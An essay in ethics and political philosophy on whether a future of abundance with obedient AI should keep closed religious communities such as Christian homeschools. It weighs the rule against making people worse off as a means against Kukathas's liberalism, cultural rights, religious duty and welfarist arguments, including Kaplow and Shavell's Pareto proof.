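# Must a good future keep ways of life that leave some people worse off? Religious communities and the rule against making people worse off as a means

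## The question and the two judgements that conflict

Ethical writing about the long-term future often starts from a hopeful case in which humanity becomes enormously rich, highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) does what people ask of it, and almost anyone can have almost any kind of life. Even then, some people would choose the life they already have. Strict religious communities are the clearest example, since for many of their members being faithful means passing their way of life on to their children intact. If life outside became much better, some members might have worse lives than they could have had elsewhere. Whether a good future must still leave room for such communities is a question in ethics and political philosophy that draws on older disputes about religious toleration, the authority of parents and what people owe to those not yet born.

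In a short online exchange about such futures, one participant proposed that a just utopia should have an opt-out, a guarantee that anyone may keep living the old kind of life, so that no one ends up strictly worse off. The participant inferred that such a utopia should allow Christian homeschools in the year 3000. A second participant agreed about the homeschools but thought this conflicted with another conviction, that people should not be made worse off as a means to an end. This participant said that it would be wrong, for example, to have wars in order to inspire poets, and that the people in the homeschools are presumably worse off. The second participant then looked for a compromise.

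The reason for an opt-out is easy to accept. Suppose a woman wants an ordinary life in a biological body on Earth, and the promise of a blissful simulated existence doesn't comfort her. If a new order took that ordinary life away, she would lose something, however much other people gained. An opt-out protects her from that loss. For devout parents, the old life includes teaching their children the faith, so a guarantee that excluded the school would not preserve it. But their surroundings will change whatever they do, which limits what any guarantee can cover. Growth of two per cent a year feels normal, yet it multiplies an economy about 380 times in three centuries. An opt-out can at most guarantee that a family may keep its own pattern of life while the world around it becomes strange.

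The objection starts from a child at the homeschool, who, unlike her parents, has no old life to keep. Her parents are worse off if their lives are worse than before the great change, and the opt-out ensures that they are not. The child is worse off if her life is worse than it would be with the upbringing available a few miles away. Both comparisons can be correct for the same family, which is much of the reason why two judgements that seem equally sensible conflict.

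The objection also relies heavily on its claim that members are "presumably" worse off. Many religious parents would presume the opposite, because they believe that a child who grows up in every comfort but never comes to know God has missed what makes a life go well. They might add goods that outsiders value too, such as lasting friendships, neighbours who help when someone is ill, and a settled sense of what one's life is for. Critics answer that the pupils may grow up without learning that much of what they believe about the age of the Earth is false, and that nobody asked them whether they wanted this upbringing. Because the claim that members are worse off is itself disputed, the argument cannot simply assume it.

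### What the question assumes

The problem is sharpest under four assumptions. They rule out answers that depend on present-day scarcity or ignorance, and are not meant as forecasts.

One assumption is that abundance reaches everybody, so no one has to work to live. At present, parents who shield their children from the wider society often do so at a financial cost, because the children may lack the qualifications and contacts that well-paid work requires. Under abundance that cost disappears. Outsiders also lose an excuse, since they can no longer say that they would offer the children something better if they could afford it.

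The AI systems in this future broadly do what people ask. They do not seize power, and they have no religious policy of their own. They will write a pastor a good school curriculum for protecting his pupils from doubt, and they will also give a good answer to a pupil who asks a hard question about it, provided she can reach a system that her elders have not restricted. Such AI could make it far cheaper and easier than ever to seal off a community.

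Power is also still widely shared. No ruler or company decides how everyone else may live. The law doesn't force every AI system to expose its users to varied opinions, nor does it give parents complete freedom to close a child off from the outside world. The question is therefore what people with very different convictions should accept from each other. What a benevolent dictator should do is a different question, and in some ways an easier one.

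Finally, people may live for a very long time. The elders who set a congregation's rules in 2025 might still be enforcing them in 3025, so customs would no longer loosen as one generation replaced another. A believer who declines life extension and dies at eighty, while her neighbours live for many centuries, also gives up far more than a believer who declines a medical treatment today, if a longer life would have been good for her.

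The case of the Sentinelese shows how much these assumptions change. They live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and are among the last Indigenous groups to keep no contact with modern civilisation, according to Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone*. One strong reason for staying away is that nobody knows how to give each islander an informed choice between ways of life without a disruption that would probably leave the islanders worse off than if no one had come. Good enough technology might remove that obstacle. People who want to leave the Sentinelese alone would then need another reason, and it is not obvious what that would be.

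### The terms

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Chronic pain lowers a painter's welfare even if it improves her paintings. A person is worse off when her welfare is lower than in some alternative, called the baseline. The baseline must be stated each time, because whether she is worse off depends on it. A clerk who leaves a miserable job for a tolerable one, having turned down a delightful one, is better off than he was last year but worse off than if he had accepted the better offer.

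The rule in the objection, called the means rule here, is that no one should be made worse off as a means to an end. A loss is a means when it helps to bring about the agent's aim. A gang leader who beats one shopkeeper so that the others will pay needs the beating to hurt. A side effect is a result that the agent foresees but that contributes nothing to the aim. Builders putting up a hospital know that the noise will wake the neighbours, but the hospital would be just as good if the neighbours slept through it. The means rule forbids what the gang leader does and doesn't apply to what the builders do, though some other rule may well apply.

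A closed community is a group that limits its members' contact with outside people and ideas in order to keep its way of life. The term is neutral. An Old Order Amish settlement that keeps television out of its homes is a mild example. An enclosed convent is also a closed community, often stricter than the Amish settlement, but every nun in it asked to join as an adult. The conflict discussed here arises over communities that people are born into.

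### Four claims that do not fit together

With the terms fixed, the clash between the two judgements comes down to four claims, each of which many people would accept on its own:

1. Closed communities of this kind should continue in a good future.
2. Some of their members are worse off in them than they would be outside.
3. No one should be made worse off as a means to an end.
4. Continuing the communities makes some of their members worse off as a means.

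Anyone who accepts the means rule and thinks that continuing the communities breaks it must conclude that the communities should not continue, which contradicts the first claim on the list. The means rule can be broken only if some members are worse off, but their being worse off is not enough to break it. They might be worse off than they would be outside although no one has made them so, or although their loss serves nobody's purpose.

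The four claims cannot all be true, so anyone answering the question has to give one up, and the main views differ in which one.

People who think that communities should be free to live as they choose accept that the communities should continue, but usually deny that anyone's loss is a means. They argue that outsiders who leave a congregation alone get nothing out of its members, so they can hardly be using them. People who think that a good future gives everyone the best life it can deny that the communities should continue, at least where their members would do better outside. They don't need the rule against making people worse off as a means, because they think the loss is reason enough, whatever purpose it serves.

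Others doubt that the means rule is true as it stands. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger may end up somewhat worse off, and the surgeon takes the kidney in order to help someone else, yet few people think that the surgeon wrongs him. If consent can make that much difference, the rule needs an exception. The exception might cover adults who choose a strict religious life, but it is much harder to see how it could cover their children. This leads to a view that keeps only part of the first claim. On this view, adults may continue to live as they like, but no community may bring up its children so that they reach adulthood with the important choices already made for them.

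One can deny that members are worse off in two different ways. The first relies on evidence about how religious people's lives go, including their satisfaction and health. The second relies on a puzzle that philosophers call the non-identity problem. Had the community dissolved a century ago, a particular girl's parents would probably never have met and she would never have been born, so it is hard to say that the community's survival has made her worse off. This puzzle does not affect the comparison between the upbringing she gets and the one she could still have now that she exists.

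The compromises differ from all of these. Someone who proposes one can accept that all four claims could turn out to be true, and then try to make one of them false. A real right to leave would let members who are losing out go elsewhere. Extra resources might compensate members for what they lose by staying.

### Allowing, preserving and intervening

The claim that closed communities "should continue" is ambiguous, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions. Allowing a community to exist means that nobody stops it. Preserving a community means that other people take steps to keep it going, such as funding it, keeping strangers away, or making sure that enough of the young stay. Intervening means acting from outside to change what members know, what they can do, or where they live.

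A person can hold that outsiders must allow a community to continue but have no duty to preserve it. If the last speakers of a dialect choose to bring up their children in another language, for example, the dialect dies and no one has wronged anybody. Saving it against their wishes would mean getting some children to speak it just so that it survives. A duty to preserve a way of life for its own sake is also hard to defend if only individuals matter morally. Sentinelese culture has no welfare of its own apart from that of individual Sentinelese, so if it deserves protection, that must be because of what it does for particular people. It is also unclear how long such a duty would last. The world might have to keep an island as it is until the islanders would have died out without protection, or until the last stars burn out in about a hundred trillion years.

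The fourth claim is much more plausible about preserving a community than about allowing it to continue. Somebody who keeps a community going because she values cultural variety, or wants a living record of how people used to live, has an aim that the members' staying helps to achieve. If staying leaves them worse off than leaving would, she is at least close to using them as a means. Somebody who merely refrains from closing the community down may have no aim that involves its members.

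Intervention comes in degrees. Conquest, with compulsory schooling and taxes, is at one end. Flooding a community with propaganda that AI has tuned to each listener uses no force, but many people would think it nearly as bad. Dropping smartphones on an island's beach is milder. Giving a mathematics textbook to someone who has asked for one, or passage out to someone who has said she wants to leave, seems hardly objectionable. One way to draw the line is by whether members can carry on as before if they choose, though this test works better for individuals than for groups. A family can throw away a leaflet left on the doormat, but can't simply carry on as before after someone has kicked in the door. An islander who ignores the phones, however, will still have neighbours who use them, and before long the life she wanted to keep may no longer exist.

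Religious missionaries, like secular reformers, intervene in other people's ways of life. In 2018, islanders on North Sentinel killed John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American evangelical missionary who had come to convert them. He saw this as his life's mission and, as Sapiens recounts, knew that he might die. A principle strong enough to rule out his visit would also protect a Christian homeschool from people equally convinced that its pupils are missing something of immense importance.

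Age makes this harder. A natural proposal is that outsiders may intervene when the person concerned would want them to, given full information and time to reflect. Adults who have spent forty years in a community may rarely want intervention under those conditions. A newborn might nearly always want it, if the question even makes sense for someone with so few settled wants. Outsiders cannot act on both of these hypothetical wishes, because hardly any of the adults, however well informed, would want every child taken away.

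## The view that communities should be free to live as they choose

People want closed communities to continue for different reasons. Some value ordinary life, and others value freedom of conscience. Some think people have a claim to the culture that formed them, and most members of the communities think the faith they pass on is true. These reasons support different conclusions, because a reason to leave a congregation alone may not be a reason to help it survive. Outsiders come closest to breaking the means rule when they help a congregation survive.

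### A right to an ordinary life

The phrase "right to normalcy" comes from a short online essay whose writer expects to be among the many people who don't want to live in a science-fiction world. The writer means a moral right rather than a legal one. If someone likes her life as it is, other people have a reason not to transform it, even if they are sure the new life would be better. The writer's test case is North Sentinel Island. Outsiders who respect the right will not drop smartphones on the beach, or make the islanders immortal just because immortality would be good for them.

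The right to live an ordinary life does not depend on showing that such a life is best. A widow may turn down a new flat and stay in a draughty farmhouse without proving that the farmhouse is better. She may also care about things that never show up in her experience. One critic of the essay suggested that anyone who wants an ordinary life could have one in a simulation, with the memory of entering it blocked, and asked how she could mind a difference she couldn't detect. But people do mind such differences. A man who wants his wife to love him does not get what he wants from a perfect imitation of a loving wife, even if he never finds out, and a family that prays for its neighbours wants those neighbours to be real.

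The writer has several doubts about the idea. The writer can't define "normal" in a world that keeps growing, relies instead on recognising it on sight, and doesn't know how long the islanders should be protected. The most telling doubt is about wanting the same treatment, because the writer finds something undignified in living as the Sentinelese would in such a future. The writer accepts it only as probably the best compromise between a love of ordinary things and a taste for extraordinary ones.

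The indignity seems to come from ignorance. A woman who has read about life extension and declines it is exercising a right. If her neighbours had all agreed never to mention it to her, they would be looking after her as wardens look after a nature reserve. The Sentinelese are mostly kept uninformed in this way, and so is a homeschooled child whose parents have chosen her books with care. Another participant thought it terrible to let people give up most of the value of their futures without consulting them, since no human culture developed with a choice between eighty years and endless life in view. This participant would not force anyone, but wanted people to learn first what they were turning down. Adults can learn this and still say no, but some communities survive partly by keeping such education out, and the proposal would change the way of life that the right was meant to protect.

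So the right to normalcy mainly supports permitting communities to live as they choose, though respecting it may also require keeping third parties away, as Indian law does by forbidding outsiders to approach North Sentinel. People who already have an ordinary life and want to keep it can claim that protection, but they lose the claim if they stop wanting that life. The right doesn't require anyone to ensure that a new generation lives the same way.

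### Kukathas on conscience and association

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a similar permission without giving ordinary life any special value. *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (Kukathas 1992) opens with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's thesis that if there are any moral rights, there is at least one, the equal right of everyone to be free. Kukathas thinks that cultural communities have no rights beyond those of their members, but that individuals may associate on almost any terms they like, which gives communities a great deal of freedom.

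Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, bases a general theory of a free society on freedom of association. The title compares a liberal society to a sea and its associations to islands, as Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review first published in 2003–04. On this view, a society is liberal because people can found associations and move between them. An association may have strict rules about dress or marriage and may expel anyone who breaks them.

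The argument starts from disagreement about how to live. European liberalism grew out of wars of religion, and Kukathas reads its early thinkers as concluding that such conflict was permanent and that politics could only make it less destructive. On this view, political institutions exist so that people who will never agree can live alongside each other. An Amish farmer may keep his church's rules as a matter of conscience, because he believes God requires it, without thinking that he ought to review his beliefs from time to time and choose among them. Many liberals prize that kind of review, which they call autonomy. But a government that tolerated only communities that encourage autonomy would be imposing one contested view of the good life on the farmer. It should instead be "indifferent" to such questions, a word Fagan quotes from Kukathas's book in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human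 Rights*, and should maintain a framework of law within which individuals and groups can live in peace. Members of every community keep the freedom to leave it.

Kukathas sharpened this view in an argument with Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights on liberal grounds. Kymlicka distinguishes protections a group claims against the wider society, such as control over land or language, from restrictions it places on its own members. He thinks liberals should endorse many of the protections and reject the restrictions, but he is reluctant to impose liberal rules on minorities by force. Kukathas calls this position ambivalent in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, a long 1997 review. If the restrictions are wrong, the state has at best an excuse for leaving them alone, whereas Kukathas thinks it is justified in doing so, because on his understanding of liberalism the state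 has no business correcting them.

He also doubts that protections and restrictions can be separated in practice, since a restriction on members is sometimes the only protection a group has. He compares such rules to the norms that people use to escape a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect. Each member of a congregation that bans phones might like to have one as long as nobody else did, but if they all got phones, they would lose the quiet life they all preferred. This is a serious defence of closed communities, and it explains why a rule can look oppressive to outsiders and sensible to the people who live under it. But it only works for members who want the community to last, because a girl who would rather live elsewhere doesn't face the dilemma that the rule is meant to solve.

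In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas distinguishes weak multiculturalism, which tolerates diversity, from strong multiculturalism, which promotes it with money and special rights. He defends the weak kind, though he admits that under it some people will give up their traditions because they have little other option. In an interview with Singapore Management University, where he was then a dean, he also found it difficult to argue for accommodations meant to preserve specific groups. Other theorists think toleration is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a state built around the majority's language and customs doesn't treat minorities as equals merely by leaving them alone.

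Kukathas's answer is a policy of benign neglect, which means declining to steer social policy towards fair outcomes. Part of his case is historical. He argues that intervention has not been benign, and that modern states have tended to make their populations uniform because uniform people are easier to count and manage. He adds that diverse people disagree about fairness itself, so telling a group that its losses were fair may only add an insult to those losses. The historical point is weaker in the hopeful future, because patient and well-informed AI might let officials intervene far more gently than they did in the twentieth century. The point about disagreement still applies, because wealthy people can still disagree about what fairness is.

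Children are a difficult case for a theory based on freedom of association, because that freedom at first belongs to their parents. In a chart of voluntary and involuntary members of minorities, Kukathas himself lists Aboriginal children and the children of migrants as involuntary.

### A right to one's own culture

In *Liberalism and the right to culture*, the Israeli philosophers Margalit and Halbertal (1994) defend the much stronger claim that people have a right to their own culture, not just to some culture or other. Their cases are Israeli Arabs and, above all, ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose communities organise life around religious law and the study of the Torah. Such communities want more than to be left alone. For example, they run their own schools and have pressed for roads through their neighbourhoods to be closed on the Sabbath.

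Other liberals, including Kymlicka and Joseph Raz, value culture mainly because it gives people options and makes those options meaningful. But if options are what matter, a richer culture might replace a poorer one. Kymlicka tries to answer this objection by pointing to the strong bonds that people generally have with their own culture. Margalit and Halbertal start from those bonds. They think a culture shapes a person's identity, including how he sees his place in society and in the universe. A Talmud student who moved to a secular quarter of Paris would gain hundreds of options but might no longer know who he was.

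Margalit and Halbertal draw three claims from this, each stronger than the last. Members may live by their culture without interference, as long as they do not harm others. They may ask the wider society to recognise their way of life. In some cases, they may also ask the state to support it so that the culture can flourish. This last claim gives the state a duty to preserve the culture, or something close to one, and Margalit and Halbertal accept the uncomfortable result that a liberal state may owe support to a culture that rejects liberalism. According to an essay in Boston Review, Halbertal believes in this right and so does not think that a liberal democracy has to be culturally neutral. He therefore sees no inherent contradiction in a Jewish liberal democracy.

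Of the non-religious arguments, this gives the best support for active help. It explains why a government should not drive a motorway through an ultra-Orthodox district even if it pays generously for every house. But it applies to identities that people already have. The student's grandchildren have no identity yet, and their upbringing will help to form one, so an argument based on identity gives no grounds for choosing one upbringing over another. The right also belongs to everybody. A secular woman in Jerusalem may see herself as a citizen of a free and argumentative society, and if that is her culture, she has a right to it as well. Abundance would end the quarrels over subsidies, but she and the student would still have to decide what to do about the street they share.

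Another objection to any duty to preserve a culture is that cultures have no welfare of their own. *Group rights and shared interests* raises this doubt about groups in general, since it is unclear whether a group has the agency or moral status needed to have well-being or hold rights. Still, some claims do seem to belong to groups. Self-determination is a familiar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* entry, since a nation's right to govern itself is more than its citizens' individual rights to run their own lives. Margalit and Halbertal can avoid most of the difficulty because they appeal to an individual's interest in keeping his identity. Kukathas avoids all of it because he gives groups no rights of their own.

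The objection still limits what outsiders owe. Alan Patten's paper *Cultural Success* distinguishes two ways of understanding cultural rights. People might have a right that their culture succeed, either by reaching some threshold or by doing as well as comparable cultures, or they might have a right to fair treatment while they try to make it succeed. A right to success quickly conflicts with other people's choices, because a culture's success always depends partly on people who may not want it. An old man who longs to hear his language again has a real interest at stake, and that is a good reason to help pay for a newspaper or a choir, but it doesn't entitle him to a grandchild who speaks the language.

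### Faith as the child's greatest good

The arguments so far would hold even if every religion were false, and for most people inside a strict religious community, they leave out the main point. The first answer in the Westminster Shorter Catechism of 1647, which generations of Presbyterian children learned by heart, is that man's chief end is to glorify God and enjoy him for ever. In Deuteronomy, Moses tells parents to teach God's commandments diligently to their children and to talk of them at home and on the road. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus asks what it profits a man to gain the whole world and lose his soul.

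If the catechism is right, a faithful girl is better off than she would be at a better-equipped school outside, although the usual welfare comparison finds her worse off. Her parents can accept that the outside school has better science teaching or more varied company. But they count her friendship with God as the largest part of her welfare, and they believe losing it would be a disaster that no number of comfortable centuries could make up for.

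Outsiders tend to see religious obedience as a restriction on choice, while believers often see it as training in something that takes years to do well. A violinist who practised scales as a child can later play what she likes, and few people say the scales violated her freedom. Augustine wrote that the human heart is restless until it rests in God. A parent who believes this will not expect a child to find rest by comparing religions from a neutral position until she is eighteen, and may doubt that a neutral position exists. A family that never prays is also showing its children how to live. This view has some merit, but a parent can teach a faith wholeheartedly without hiding that other people reject it.

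Religious authors usually present this teaching as a duty. The Second Vatican Council of the Catholic Church declared in 1965 that parents have a most serious obligation to educate their children because they gave them life. On this view, a law that stops parents from doing so forces them to fail their children and disobey God, which is a more serious burden than frustrating a preference. Whether religious children also do better by measures that outsiders accept, such as health or satisfaction with life, is a separate empirical question.

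On this account, believers have a duty to pass on their faith, not just permission to do so. Unbelievers have no such duty under it, because they reject its premise, and members of rival faiths would each want to preserve a different community. In a society that contains all of these groups, everyone can still see from the account how much is at stake for religious parents, which is a weighty reason to let them teach their faith to their children.

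The belief that a child's salvation outweighs everything else can also become a reason to take children from their parents. In 1858 papal police in Bologna removed a six-year-old boy, Edgardo Mortara, from his Jewish parents because a servant had secretly baptised him when he was a sick baby, and the law of the Papal States did not let Jews bring up a Christian. The officials could reason from this belief just as devout parents do. Mortara became a priest and later defended his removal. His approval hardly settles whether the removal was right, since the disputed upbringing had shaped his views. The same is true of contented adults in any closed community.

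So the religious case for leaving communities alone needs a principle about parents as well as a belief about salvation. Thomas Aquinas offered such a principle in the thirteenth century. He thought baptism very important, yet he argued that baptising Jewish children against their parents' will would violate natural justice, because a child who can't yet reason is in her parents' care. He held that once she can reason, others may persuade her but not compel her, and she may accept the Christian faith without her parents' consent. He applied this unevenly, since he allowed compulsion against Christians who abandoned their faith. An even-handed version would protect the homeschool from the state and also let the pastor's daughter decide against her father's religion when she is old enough.

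### Power inside the community

The pastor's daughter raises the other main objection, that a group's freedom can become power over its weaker members. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin pressed this objection on behalf of women and girls in particular. A well-known example is the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, which adopted a rule in 1939 that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but excluded the children of women who did the same. Julia Martinez, whose children had grown up there, challenged the rule, and in 1978 the United States Supreme Court held that she could not bring the claim in federal court. The Pueblo kept its authority over membership, and her children remained excluded. For Raphael Cohen-Almagor, the general dilemma is whether a liberal state should help women whose group discriminates against them or treat the matter as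 the group's private business.

Critics of Kukathas focus on whether members can really leave. Fagan calls it nonsense to suppose that they always can as long as the law lets them. A person who leaves needs the means to start again and outsiders willing to accept her, and some women have neither. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but conclude that his reliance on exit fails to achieve it. A dissenter in a community that enforces its beliefs may have to move away from her family to live by her conscience.

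Kukathas replies, in part, that leaders have only as much authority as their members recognise, and that the state should not add to it. He thinks group rights do harm here, because officials who want to recognise a group must first decide who speaks for it, and so take sides in its internal quarrels. He would also ask who is going to protect the weak, and with what powers. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families in the name of assimilation and the children's own good, and they could do so because the state was far stronger than any elder. Kukathas notes that a liberal society can tolerate a community and still offer its dissenters sanctuary, campaign against practices it dislikes, or withdraw resources it has been providing.

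In another 1997 essay, on cultural toleration, Kukathas openly granted that his position would tolerate communities that leave children unschooled, arrange their marriages or deny them conventional medicine. As Norton observes, most liberals think freedom of association and exit are necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are also enough.

The reply works better against group rights than against the objection. Even if the state grants elders no special powers, they still control the house and the school, and can still rely on a daughter's fear of never seeing her mother again. Abundance would help in part, because a woman who left would have a home and an income. But it wouldn't give her back her family, or help her if she had never learned that she could leave.

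The hopeful future makes that last condition a harder problem for Kukathas. He argued that whole societies find it difficult to stay isolated, because trade, travel, foreign books and even imported food bring other ways of life to people's attention, and no nation had been able or willing to shut all of them out. A restless teenager in a strict community learns in much the same way that there is somewhere else to go. She might not learn this if her elders could use AI to vet everything she reads and everyone she talks to. Kukathas's defenders would then have to decide whether an outsider who gets a message through to her, saying only that she may leave, is respecting her freedom or interfering with the community's.

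## The view that a good future gives everyone the best life it can

A welfarist would judge the message to the restless girl by how her life and other people's lives would go if she received it. Welfarism is the view that one outcome is better than another only because of how well individuals' lives go in each. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the law professor Chang (2000) uses the economist Amartya Sen's definition, under which the ranking of outcomes must depend only on individuals' welfare and must rise as their welfare rises. On this view, anyone who wants to keep a way of life that lowers its members' welfare has to point to a gain in welfare elsewhere. A custom's age and the fact that people chose it freely don't count in its favour by themselves, though both may matter through their effects on how people live.

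Welfarism is broader than utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. A welfarist may give extra weight to people whose lives go badly, and so deny that the contentment of a congregation's elders makes up for the misery of a few of its young members.

Welfarists also disagree about what welfare is. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) describes three main accounts, on which welfare consists in pleasant experience, in getting what one wants, or partly in goods such as knowledge and friendship that are worth having whatever one feels about them. These accounts mostly agree in practice today, because money, education and health help on all of them, but they would diverge in a society able to design new kinds of minds and experiences. A contented Amish farmer might be far below the maximum on the first account and very near it on the second. On the third,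 his friendships would raise his welfare and his false beliefs about the age of the Earth would lower it, though he would say that the list of goods should also include God.

Sen thought welfarism ignored too much. He imagined a government that raises a poor man's welfare either by taxing a rich man or by letting the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure. If each man ends up with the same welfare either way, a welfarist must call the two outcomes equally good. The philosopher Bernard Williams had a similar worry, that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing a small minority whose mere presence disgusts a prejudiced majority. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism, replied that real hatred is never intense enough for that. But as Chang points out, it needn't be intense if the majority is large enough. In a world of a hundred billion people, even mild distaste for a sect of three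 hundred could add up to a great deal.

### The cost of keeping the old life

The welfarist case against closed communities is strongest when the alternative is a much longer and better life. Suppose that people outside live for a thousand years. A believer who declines life extension and dies at eighty gives up 920 years. A thirty-year-old who dies today after refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds gives up perhaps fifty. If welfare simply adds up over time, the future believer loses about eighteen times as much, and even more if each lost year would have been better than a good year today. A child whose parents impose the old life on her may lose just as much without having chosen it.

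The online participant who wanted people to learn what they were turning down worried about losses on this scale. The participant thought it seemed harsh to let traditional beliefs, such as the belief that death gives life its meaning, keep guiding so many lives once those beliefs no longer served any practical purpose. Yet the participant would not have forced bliss on anyone, because people's own preferences should still count, even if following them meant losing a great deal of value. That position is reasonable, but anyone who holds it accepts that lost value, however large, does not always justify making a decision for someone else.

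The sums also assume that each extra year of life adds as much welfare as the one before. The nine-hundredth year might add less than the thirtieth, and Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that welfare over a lifetime may grow more slowly than the lifetime does. A believer who dies at eighty could then lose much less than the number of missed years suggests, though probably still a great deal.

Whether people can undo the choice matters more. A girl who leaves her homeschool at twenty has 980 years to learn geology. If she dies at eighty because her elders taught her to refuse treatment, she has no time left to change her mind. A welfarist could therefore tolerate a lot of strange schooling while objecting strongly to a community that lets its young members grow old and die. But the schooling matters much more if it determines whether she will ever want to leave.

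### Why a pleasant and free future might fall short

Many people would be satisfied with a future in which everybody is happy and lives as they like. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one version "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many groups and cultures, bargaining has replaced war, and very few animals suffer. A Christian homeschool would fit in easily. On the view they call "easygoing liberalism", this is about as good as a future needs to be, because material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough.

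Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that common-sense utopia would be "mostly great", which they define as having at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They use gambles to compare the value of futures. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first future and humanity's early extinction would be better than the second future for certain. So if common-sense utopia is not mostly great, a coin toss between the best feasible future and early extinction would be better than having common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this kind of claim is not intuitively obvious, but they conclude that even a wonderful future could miss most of the value that was possible.

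They argue partly from history that, since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with grave wrongs such as slavery or the subjection of women, and often even the victims didn't see that they were wrong. These wrongs came from prevailing moral beliefs, and greater wealth alone would not have ended them. A rich future could also contain wrongs that its inhabitants, who mostly get what they want, fail to notice. The essay makes the same point about the present from several moral perspectives. Someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions living in misery on farms every year, while on most religious views the catastrophe is that most people follow the wrong faith or none. A strict pastor could therefore agree with the two philosophers that a free and happy world may have gone badly wrong, and say that his own community is the exception.

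Some of the possible future wrongs on their list are directly relevant to closed communities. If inequality is bad in itself, a world where some groups live short, natural lives beside neighbours with extraordinarily long and enhanced ones may be a catastrophe. But if variety matters, a world of nearly identical lives, each designed for maximum welfare, could lose almost everything of value. So it might be a terrible mistake either to close the communities or to keep them.

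Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many such factors, so that a low score on any one makes the total low. With five factors, a future that reached 80 per cent on each would have about a third of the possible value. Multiplying the factors is a large assumption, because averaging the five scores would give the same future 80 per cent.

Their other argument is about how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. A future is then mostly great only if people use most of the resources within reach, including distant galaxies, nearly as well as possible, so common-sense utopia might fall far short. On a bounded view, value levels off as resources grow, so a fairly small civilisation could come close to the maximum.

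Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that many bounded views are harder to satisfy than they seem. Suppose the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things level off separately. In an enormous civilisation, more good things then add almost nothing, because the good side has nearly reached its limit, but the first bad things still have their full effect. On one natural way of modelling this, a future fails to be mostly great even if only one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things. A view can avoid this result by subtracting the bad from the good before the levelling off, provided it counts only the difference humanity makes to the universe. But then a tiny shift in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one, which is hard to believe.

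None of this makes common-sense utopia a bad place to live. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking that a future must be barren or hollow if it is worth only a tiny fraction of the best one.

### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

A defender of old ways of life might reply that some things matter apart from anyone's welfare, such as the survival of an ancient liturgy. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) offer a proof that anyone who gives weight to something besides welfare must sometimes reject the Pareto principle. In the form they use, this principle holds that if everybody is better off in one outcome than in another, the first outcome is better.

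The proof starts by supposing that someone gives every possible outcome a score, and that the score does not depend on welfare alone. There must then be two outcomes in which each person has the same welfare but the scores differ, because otherwise everyone's welfare would be enough to fix the score. In the case of the liturgy, the two outcomes are Kept, where the liturgy survives, and Lost, where it does not. Nobody's life goes better or worse in Kept than in Lost, but Kept scores 100 and Lost scores 90 because the liturgy survives in Kept.

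Lost-plus is the same as Lost, except that every person has a little more of something everyone wants, such as money. Everyone is better off in Lost-plus than in Lost, and therefore better off than in Kept. The next step requires continuity, which here is the assumption that a small enough change in people's money makes only a small change in the score. Some gift must then be small enough to raise the score by less than ten points, say from 90 to 91. With that gift, Kept still scores higher than Lost-plus, although everyone is worse off in Kept.

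The same reasoning works for any gap between the scores, however small, because the gift can be smaller still. *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) uses the example of a rule that wrongdoers must compensate their victims. It compares this rule with a system in which wrongdoers pay higher fines and social insurance supports the victims, so that each person is as well off as under the rule. If the insurance system then saves a penny per person, everybody is better off under it, but a firm believer in compensation still has to prefer the rule.

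Kaplow and Shavell also give a simpler argument that doesn't need continuity. If everyone is in the same position, each as likely as anyone else to cause an accident or suffer one, then a fair rule that produces less welfare overall than some other rule must produce less for each person. They think this case matters because tests of impartiality, such as asking what people would choose without knowing who they will be, deliberately put everyone in the same position.

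The proof is a serious problem for anyone who wants to preserve a culture for its own sake. It doesn't apply to parents who believe that knowing God is the largest part of their daughter's welfare, because their reason is already about welfare. It also can't show that closing a community would be an improvement, since the parents who lose their school would object that they are worse off.

### Replies to the proof

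In a second article, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), Chang attacks the proof's assumptions. He notes that one could rank outcomes by welfare and use fairness only to break ties. Kept would then beat Lost, but any gain to everyone, however small, would put Lost-plus ahead of both. This ranking never breaks the Pareto principle, and it escapes the proof by giving up continuity. Kaplow and Shavell answer that nobody takes seriously a value that a billionth of a cent can outweigh. This seems right as an answer to the tie-breaker. Woo (2018) also finds the continuity assumption problematic, but derives the theorem from a weaker assumption, designed to stop small errors from turning into large ones, so rejecting continuity may not be enough to escape the result.

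Chang's main proposal gives fairness a larger role. He holds that each person has a right to the fairest available outcome and may waive that right. If another outcome is better for everybody, they all waive the right and take it. If even one person would lose by the change, she can insist on the fair outcome, however much the others would gain. Somebody stands to lose in nearly every real dispute, so fairness would usually decide the outcome. It could protect the sect of three hundred from its hundred billion neighbours, because a theory of fairness can exclude the neighbours' distaste.

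Kaplow and Shavell ask who decides which preferences to ignore. A theory that ignored every preference about other people would ignore parents' love for their children. Chang would ignore such preferences only when satisfying them makes somebody else worse off. That seems to protect the sect from its neighbours' preferences, but it would also protect a daughter from parents who want her to stay devout, if staying devout is bad for her.

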